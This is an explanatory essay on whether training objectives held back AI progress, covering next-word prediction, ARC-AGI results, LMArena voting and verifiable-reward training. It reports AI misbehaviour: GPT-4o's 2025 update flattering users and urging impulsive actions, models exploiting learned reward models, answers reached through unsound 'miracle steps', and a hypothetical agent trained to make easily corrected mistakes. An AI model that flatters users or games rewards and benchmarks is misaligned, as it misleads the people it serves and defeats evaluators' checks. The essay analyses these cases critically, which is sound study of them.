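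Later training on human feedback improved truthfulness more than extra size did. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as the original. In 2023, it reported that the pretrained GPT-4 model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that most of the improvement came after training on human feedback.

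TruthfulQA is no longer much use for comparing models. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, and in January 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that using a few simple rules, without the questions, was enough to score nearly 80% on its multiple-choice version. Evans and colleagues released a corrected version the same month. Fixing popular misconceptions also leaves other errors. Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 that pretraining produces some false statements even from error-free text.

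The history of TruthfulQA is fairly weak evidence that the wrong objective slows progress. Pretraining led models to repeat common misconceptions, but developers reduced the problem within about a year without giving up pretraining. A more serious objection to pretraining is that prediction is the wrong way to learn.

### The case that the field bet on the wrong kind of learning

François Chollet made the best-known version of this charge to Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He said OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by probably five to ten years because it had caused the leading labs to stop publishing their research and had set off so much excitement about language models that they had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, still presented the remark in October 2026 as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence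 in language models.

Only the second reason concerns objectives, since secrecy would slow research whatever the labs were training their models to do. Language models took attention away from other research, which is closer to the wrong-objective claim. But the same excitement also brought in money and researchers, and Chollet didn't estimate how much of that would have come anyway.

The date AGI arrives could refute Chollet's estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay, because an event can't delay AGI by five years unless AGI arrives at least five years after it. If the setback began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AGI before late 2027 would refute the whole range, and AGI before late 2032 would refute the high end.

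Chollet's remark is based on his 2019 theory, which defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. A system that has memorised a million solutions may therefore be very skilled but not very intelligent. On this view, next-word prediction gives a model many patterns it can reuse but does little to help it with a problem unlike any in the training text. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a few examples. In 2025 he co-founded a lab, Ndea, to work on this.

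Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, objects both to the data language models learn from and to what they predict. In an interview covered by Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he said that scaling up language models won't produce human-level AI. A typical model learns from about 30 trillion tokens, which a person reading twelve hours a day would need about 400,000 years to finish. A four-year-old has already taken in more raw data through sight and touch.

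The arithmetic is roughly right. Four years contain about 16,000 waking hours. At LeCun's usual estimate of 2 megabytes a second, the eyes take in about 115 trillion bytes in that time, compared with perhaps 90 trillion for the text. But neighbouring moments of vision are nearly identical, so a byte of video usually contains much less new information than a byte of text. LeCun replies that this redundancy is what makes learning by prediction possible. Children born blind are harder for his argument to explain, because they learn to reason without most of this visual data.

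LeCun has also argued that models which write one token at a time are bound to go astray. If each token has an independent chance e of leaving the set of acceptable answers, and the model can't recover, then the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of introducing an error, a 500-token answer has a 0.7% chance of being correct. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake. A model that goes back and corrects its mistakes has a much better chance, and labs now train models to do that.

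He proposes having a model predict an internal representation of what it will see, instead of every word or pixel. A model watching a car drive past trees could then represent where the car was going and ignore the exact movement of each leaf.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, when its goal should be to predict what will happen. He argued that because its predictions don't change the world, it gets no feedback on whether it did the right thing. He wants agents that act, see the consequences and keep learning throughout their lives.

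Many people in the labs cite Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* in favour of language models. It argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Language models use that computing power, but they also depend on a large amount of human writing. Sutton told Patel that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, and he doubted that adding reinforcement learning to a language model would produce such systems. He said that in past cases, researchers who began with human knowledge became too attached to it.

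The three critics would therefore have spent the money differently. Chollet's alternative is the easiest to test, because he also built the benchmark.

### What happened on Chollet's own test

In the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The puzzles need very little knowledge, and each uses a new rule. For years the results supported Chollet, who noted in a December 2024 statement (reproduced in Willison, 2024) that scores had taken four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5, a much larger model, scored only about 10%, while people consistently scored above 95%.

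OpenAI's o3 broke the pattern by scoring 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering, and had also trained it on the benchmark's public training puzzles. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said o3 showed an ability to adapt that no earlier GPT model had. According to The Decoder, he now saw 2024 as the year research turned to test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to each new problem as it works on it.

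That explanation was a reasonable reading of the scores and let Chollet keep his criticism of pretraining. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that runs the tests, still found that the best models' reasoning was limited by what their knowledge covered. It also warned that this was contaminating benchmarks in new ways.

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 that spring to get around this. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. At the launch, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress toward AGI, and such a rise took less than six months.

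| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| By September | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's adapter | 99.9% |

Buntz (2026) reports the launch score in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the June score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores for Sol and Opus 5. It also reports that Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles.

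ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms both of Astra's results on the new test. The results differ because they used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets every model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely shared comparison of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. On the standard harness, the scores to compare are 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. On the other, OpenAI estimated that Sol would score about 30%, according to intenex, a commenter on Hacker News. The improvement is very large on either harness, although Opus 5 had already achieved part of it. TNW adds that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia.

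ARC-AGI-3 scores players on how many actions they need, as well as on whether they clear each level. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This matters for Chollet's theory because the number of actions measures how much experience a player needs to learn a new game. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

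People are still far ahead on another measure of efficiency, cost per game. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Chollet put Astra's cost at about $360 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

According to Latent Space, Chollet said models had mastered the benchmark about twice as fast as he expected, and he took this as a sign of rapid progress in agents. His foundation called Astra a "step-function change" in what the best models can do, but declined to call it AGI because the games are small and have fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027.

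Chollet had also predicted in February that the test would last about a year and that scores would rise quickly if the labs targeted it directly, as he said they had with ARC-AGI-2, according to a post that another commenter quotes in the same Hacker News discussion. OpenAI says the settings in its adapter weren't aimed at ARC-AGI-3, but any of Astra's training might still have been. Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as Sol. Such a large jump on one test with no gain on a broad average gives some reason to suspect that ARC-AGI-3 measures something narrower than general capability, that OpenAI had prepared for it, or both.

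### Whether prediction won or needed rescuing

OpenAI credits Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so both sides can cite it as support. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote its notes in its own compact shorthand, a kind of algebra for the objects and rules in each game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols and rules, calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world. He also admits that outsiders don't know how the system works or how robust this ability is.

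This partly vindicates Marcus and Chollet at best. They were right that symbolic models help with unfamiliar problems, but they expected that researchers would have to build the machinery for such models. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, a trained language model came up with this shorthand itself.

Marcus had made a broader objection in February, before Astra, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. They argued that similar answers can come from very different processes, so a high score doesn't show that a system is intelligent. They cited pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, even new ones, without any sign of broader reasoning. This is a fair warning about reading too much into one benchmark. It is less useful for deciding whether the labs lost time, because a model that reliably handles new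 problems is progress even if it does so in an unfamiliar way.

LeCun's narrower claim, that making pretrained models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, has held up. Nobody has reached it that way, and the labs have stopped relying on that approach alone. His broader claim, that language models are systems with a huge memory that don't invent new solutions, has held up badly. OpenAI's announcement of Astra includes a new proof, which the model helped produce, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous record of 240.

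Sutton can point out that the large gains came once models were trained on the results of their own actions, but his doubts about starting from human text look weaker. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes earns a reward, and a model that knows nothing almost never earns one. If a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model picks each token at random from 50,000, it will produce that answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. A pretrained model may already succeed once in a hundred. In games like Go, a program can start from random play because every game has a winner, but in most useful work random attempts almost never succeed.

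Another ARC Prize result is relevant to Sutton's argument. Using OpenAI's adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard harness. On this test, keeping track of earlier turns seems to matter more than thinking hard before each move. Keeping track of turns is a kind of learning from experience, but it lasts only as long as the game and doesn't change the model's parameters, so the result doesn't settle Sutton's case for agents that keep learning.

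Next-word prediction had to be supplemented with reinforcement learning, but pretraining on it also made the reinforcement learning work. The years in which ARC scores barely moved could be a real delay, if labs could have added reinforcement learning successfully much earlier. They could also be the time it took to build models good enough to benefit from it. Telling these explanations apart would require applying the same reinforcement learning to models with different pretraining, at large scale, and no lab has published that experiment.

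### Other things a model could predict

In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta (2024) trained models of 300 million to 13 billion parameters to predict several upcoming tokens at once, and compared them with models trained to predict only the next token. The idea is that a model predicting four tokens ahead can't rely on local patterns alone. At 13 billion parameters, the multi-token models solved 12% more problems on HumanEval, a programming test, and 17% more on MBPP, another programming test, than next-token models of the same size. The smallest multi-token models did worse than their next-token counterparts, and there was no gain on multiple-choice tests of general language ability.

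DeepSeek used a modest version of this for its V3 model, predicting one extra token. Its 2024 technical report compares models trained with and without the extra prediction at 228.7 billion parameters, much closer to the size of a leading model. The extra prediction raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 44.5% to 53.7%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.5% to 66.6%. The two models were almost equally good at predicting ordinary text, so comparing only their cross-entropy loss would have missed the nine-point difference in programming.

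Other teams have tried LeCun's idea of predicting representations. Jihoon Tack and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, trained models of up to 1.38 billion parameters to predict both the next token and concepts extracted from another model's internal activity. The largest matched an ordinary model with 21.5% fewer training tokens. LeCun himself worked on *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2025), which teaches a model to predict the representation of one version of some content from another version, such as a piece of code from its English description. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model this way raised its accuracy at turning descriptions into search patterns from about 57% to 71%, though that is a narrow task.

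These results suggest that plain next-word prediction isn't the best possible objective, but they don't suggest that it has delayed progress by years. A saving of 21.5% means the ordinary model needs about 27% more text to catch up, and a lab can cover that with a somewhat larger budget. All four methods also keep next-word prediction and add something to it.

LeCun's full proposal would drop next-word prediction, and the evidence for doing so comes mostly from video. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), with about a billion parameters, learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting representations. After training on another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and place unfamiliar objects, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. A language model can't learn to do this from text alone, but V-JEPA 2 can't write programs or prove theorems, so no one has yet compared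 the two approaches on the same task with similar resources.

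## Human votes and engagement as targets

Prediction error doesn't measure which of two accurate answers a user would prefer, so labs collect human judgments. They pay raters to compare answers, record thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in their own products, and follow the results on LMArena, where the public compares models from different labs.

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company that runs it is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The site shows the models' names only afterwards, so that their reputations can't influence the vote.

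### From votes to ratings and rewards

The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. Each AI model has a strength π, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes, then rescales them to look like chess ratings. The rescaling amounts to R = 1000 + 400 log₁₀ π, where π is a model's strength. A model rated 100 points above another, such as 1300 against 1200, is 10^0.25, or 1.78, times as strong. It should win 1.78/2.78 = 64% of their battles and lose the other 36%.

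The site first used the Elo system from chess, which keeps updating ratings because players improve and decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post from the founding group, announced the switch to Bradley–Terry, which suits AI models better because many of them don't change. Under either system, a rating predicts how often voters will choose a model but doesn't show why.

Labs also use the formula in training, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains. Here the competitors are individual answers. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts it to lower

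loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a difference in scores into a probability. LMArena needs only one number for each model, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has voted on. It does this by learning what winning answers have in common, and length is one of the easiest features to detect. Training a language model hard against such scores produces the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

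Votes on LMArena can feed into this process. When a developer tests an unreleased model there, the company gives the developer the conversations to help improve the model, according to Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. In July 2026, the company also began using reward models built from millions of its users' votes to rank models, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*.

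### What wins a vote

LMArena's own researchers measured how much presentation matters. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, wanted to know why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. They added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, so that it could credit part of a win to style. For length, they used

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

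This treats 500 and 520 tokens as nearly equal, but 20 and 40 as very different. Length was by far the most important style feature. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

The adjustment can also overcorrect. If a longer answer won because it explained the reasoning, the regression would treat some real quality as style. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials to separate quality from style.

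In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone to the analysis, with a Gemini model classifying each chatbot's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same advantage as a 100-point lead. That figure isn't adjusted for other factors, and tone mattered much less once the researchers included length and formatting. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, over five times the size of any other, and the coefficient for emojis was practically zero (−0.004).

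So Edwin Chen's advice for climbing the leaderboard is about one-third right. Longer answers help a lot, bold type helps slightly, and emojis don't seem to help once the model controls for the cheerful tone and heavy formatting that usually accompany them. Neither analysis measured flattery, which differs from a cheerful tone in that it tells users their ideas are better than they are.

Edwin Chen also cites Surge AI's review of 500 votes, in which the company disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI published two examples. In one, voters preferred an answer that put a line of Dorothy's from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. In the other, they preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, though the rectangular pan has almost twice the area.

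The examples are convincing, but the percentage is hard to interpret. If reviewers and voters had only two choices, random votes would produce 50% disagreement, so the voters would be doing slightly worse than chance. That is hard to reconcile with *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the founders' academic paper, which found that users' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Surge may have counted ties as disagreements or picked votes between closely matched answers. It doesn't say how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, or how often its reviewers agreed with each other. Surge also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells expert review as the alternative.

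Voters who click at random shrink the gaps between models, but enough votes will still reveal the right order. Suppose careful voters prefer model A to model B 80% of the time, but 60% of voters click at random. A still wins 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62% of the votes. A shared taste for long answers, however, can change the order, and collecting more votes doesn't fix it.

### The best of 27

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed data on about two million leaderboard battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site itself, which showed that some developers were testing many unreleased models under code names. Meta had 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, plus 16 on the image leaderboard, and Google had 10. A developer could publish the score of its best version and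 keep the others private. The conference version of the paper doesn't name Meta, but reports that the developer with 27 variants made one model public, which ranked second.

The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which competes with these companies, and that they began the study after noticing that LMArena was showing Cohere's model less often than its rivals'.

Testing many versions and publishing only the best score raises that score even if all the versions are equally good, as with picking the best of five checkpoints. For a model evenly matched with its opponents, the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n rating points, ignoring ties and uncertainty in the opponents' ratings. The table shows how far above its true rating the top version scores on average.

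| Equally good versions tested | Lead in standard errors | Lead with 1,200 votes each | Lead with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 23 | 14 |

If 27 versions each received 1,200 votes, the highest-scoring one would appear 20 points better than it is. That error would raise its expected share of the votes against an equal opponent from 50% to only 53%, but it can matter in a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Both scores had a margin of error of around 20 points, so the gap was ordinary noise.

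Arena made this last point in its reply, and estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, close to the table's 14. It said that the paper's much larger estimates came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Those estimates are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena added that the bias disappears as new votes come in, which is true if the site keeps testing the released model.

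But versions of a model usually differ. The team also submitted two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates by Cohere's internal measures. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Chance is less likely to explain a gap of that size. Arena considers such selection useful because it helps developers find their best model. That is right if voters prefer the more capable version. But if they prefer a version because it writes more, new votes will repeat the mistake, because later voters will also prefer long answers.

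Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain by training on LMArena data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training data that came from LMArena. They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult LMArena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of LMArena data | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
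|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper takes the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to LMArena. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and brief training on chat prompts is unlikely to teach a model much law or chemistry. The extra data could have made the model more helpful with the kinds of question people ask, or only better at scoring well with the judge. Arena objected that the experiment contains no human votes. Even so, changing the training data was an easy way to double the win rate, and 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

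The two sides also argued about fairness. Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024, while Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs. Arena also rejected the claim that open models received only about 9% of the data and put their share at 40.9%. Most of that disagreement is about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues reported 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with public weights, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

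### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena. The downloadable version was different.

After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. It said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the model's answers in these battles were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

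Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules didn't forbid customised models, and the model's label included "Experimental". But Meta used the score to advertise a different version from the one that had received it.

A fall from second place to 32nd is strong evidence that vote scores can mislead. The difference is too large to be luck, which accounts for only about 20 points in the table above. Both versions were Maverick models, so most of the difference probably came from the tuning for conversation. It is much less clear how much research time Meta diverted. Labs often finish a project with several candidate versions anyway, so the count of 27 versions doesn't show how many researchers worked on the leaderboard or for how long.

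### What LMArena changed

The company changed its methods several times after these disputes. In July 2025 it strengthened its filters against repeated prompts, which remove about 10% of votes, and against conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also describes a new system that gives more weight to battles between models that appear less often. Because this widened the margins of error, more models now tie. The site has since added a rank spread, the range of places each model could plausibly hold.

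Under the current policy, a developer that gets a model listed before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Scores from private testing remain preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. These rules address both the Maverick problem and the luck of picking the best of 27. An earlier version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* from April 2026, let developers choose the instructions their public models ran with, but the current one does not include that permission.

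Arena didn't adopt the first recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which was to publish every score. Developers can still test several versions in private and see the results first. Arena presents this as a benefit and tells visitors that their feedback can directly influence which models move forward. That statement supports Edwin Chen's claim that votes affect what labs release, although it doesn't show that votes changed any training run.

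None of this has hurt the leaderboard's standing. TNW (2026) reported in June that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cited its rankings when they launched models, and that Arena, the company behind it, had annualized revenue of $100 million. By October Arena had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Much of its business is selling detailed evaluations to the labs it ranks, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, as Surge does.

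Scale AI, another data supplier, launched a competing leaderboard in September 2025 that uses public votes and adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, the interface encourages users to continue with the winning model after they vote. People may choose more carefully if they expect to work with the winner.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of user approval distorting a model is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the rollout the next day. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

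In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, train the model away from flattery and let users choose between several personalities.

OpenAI published a second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It says the update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

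A small change in weights can have this effect. As an invented example, suppose that flattery lowers an answer's main reward by 2 points and raises its thumbs reward by 3. If the thumbs reward has 30% of the weight, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.5. If it has 50%, flattery raises the combined reward by 0.5, and training pushes the model toward flattery instead of away from it.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Results were generally good on its standard evaluations of mathematics, coding and general chat, but the company had no release test for flattery. The small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. That test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had caused the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released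 it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, it added tests for flattery to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release.

OpenAI's two explanations don't quite agree about the thumbs data. In April it described the data as part of how it normally teaches its models, but in May it said this update had introduced a reward based on the data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI was using the data this way for the first time, and said that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI considered the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means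 something went wrong.

Neither explanation mentions LMArena. OpenAI blames feedback from its own users, so its account does not support Surge's claim that OpenAI's pursuit of a top rank was largely responsible for the flattery.

### Time spent and return visits

A thumbs-up measures approval of one answer, while engagement metrics measure how often people return and how long they stay. The firmest evidence that engagement metrics influence AI models is OpenAI's statement that it looks at usage patterns in its A/B tests. OpenAI therefore uses these metrics to help decide which version to release, even if it doesn't use them in training.

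Evidence that labs train for engagement is weaker. In a June 2026 interview with Every, Edwin Chen said he had heard that many leading labs had goals for LMArena, but he said only that labs "may be" aiming for a billion daily users or a billion minutes of conversation. He described a chatbot that added clickbait offers to its answers. When a colleague asked how to repair a refrigerator, it offered secrets about mice and rats. Training for longer sessions could cause this, but so could a clumsy instruction to suggest a next step. Chen wouldn't name the model.

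Time spent is also an ambiguous measure. Someone may spend an hour with a chatbot because it is useful, because it is addictive, or because it keeps getting the answer wrong. As agents do more work unattended, a good one may need little of the user's time.

Other kinds of user behaviour can be more informative than time spent or votes. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents partly on whether users download the files an agent produces, express disapproval, try again or have to correct it. A downloaded file is some evidence that the user got what they wanted.

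These measures also had flaws. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that the original "steerability" score counted how often an agent fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. An agent that was right the first time earned no credit, so a lab could have raised its score by training its agent to make easily corrected mistakes. Arena replaced the formula in September. Two weeks later, it fixed a similar flaw in its score for recovering from failed computer commands, which had ignored sessions without failures.

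### Whether chasing votes held labs back

These cases are mostly about style and truthfulness. OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics and coding did not detect the flattery in GPT-4o, and the company withdrew that version within days. Surge could reply that truthfulness is part of capability, because an assistant that gets the size of a cake pan wrong is worse at helping with a cake. This objection is reasonable if a reward model learns to favor confident errors. But a model that can do the calculation and flatters the user instead has a different problem, which developers can fix without discovering anything new.

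Maverick's weaknesses may have led Meta to chase votes, although Meta is the obvious candidate for a lab that fell behind by chasing them. The downloadable version of Maverick ranked below older models and struggled with long documents in other tests. Tuning a separate version for chat doesn't explain those weaknesses, and a company with a disappointing model has more reason to look for a flattering score. By April 2026, LMArena was listing models from Meta's new Muse family.

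Anthropic has had the opposite experience. In 2024, its Claude models ranked higher after the adjustment for length and formatting than on raw votes, so their plainer style was losing them votes. AI Info Trend's blog post *Which AI Model Reigns Supreme in 2026?* reports that by 2026 they led the voting for text and code. This fits Edwin Chen's view that Anthropic benefited from choosing better objectives. It also suggests that capability eventually wins votes, unless Claude's style changed to one that voters like.

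OpenAI and Google are harder to fit into his argument. In November 2024 a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a ChatGPT model on the 20th and another Gemini model on the 21st. Singh and colleagues reasonably infer that companies can't trade first place this quickly unless they are testing several versions at once. Both companies competed hard for the top rank and are still among the leading developers. Either the competition did little to slow their progress, or it slowed all the leading labs by a similar amount, in which case comparing the labs wouldn't reveal the effect.

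## Automatically checked tasks as targets

Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether a final answer equals 809. The answer's length and tone don't affect the result, so these rewards are harder to win with style than human votes are. They also cost much less, and labs now use them heavily to train models in mathematics and programming. But a check covers only part of what a lab wants, and training can raise the reward without improving the rest.

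### How the training works

The Chinese lab DeepSeek published an unusually full account of this training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with its pretrained V3 model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. For each problem, the training goes through four steps:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts.
2. A program checks each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
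3. A formula compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem.
4. Training makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely. Two safeguards limit how far the model can move in one update and how far it can drift from an earlier version of itself.

The formula in the third step is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's reward and A is its advantage over the group. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

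DeepSeek had introduced the group comparison a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The comparison replaces a second model that older methods used to estimate the expected reward.

The first version, R1-Zero, made about 5.3 million attempts in training. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its work, although DeepSeek had given it no demonstrations of this. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

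The narrow target had side effects. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's performance, and also trained it on other kinds of work. For that other work, DeepSeek used a learned model of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because using it for longer could lead to reward hacking.

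### Right answers from bad reasoning

A check on the final answer can reject a correct answer because of its format, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. It can also accept a correct answer that the model reached by a bad method. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes.

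Their "miracle steps" are places where a muddled solution suddenly arrives at the right answer. They studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained only with rewards for correct final answers, and they suspect that it often remembered the answer. When they made it answer without any working, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems where its solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% where they had other flaws.

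Stronger models less often reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. The team chose 32 questions on which the small model's reasoning had been bad in every correct answer. On these questions, GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and the smaller o4-mini's was unsound in 12 of 25. The rates are probably lower on ordinary questions, since the team picked these 32 for being easy to get right by accident.

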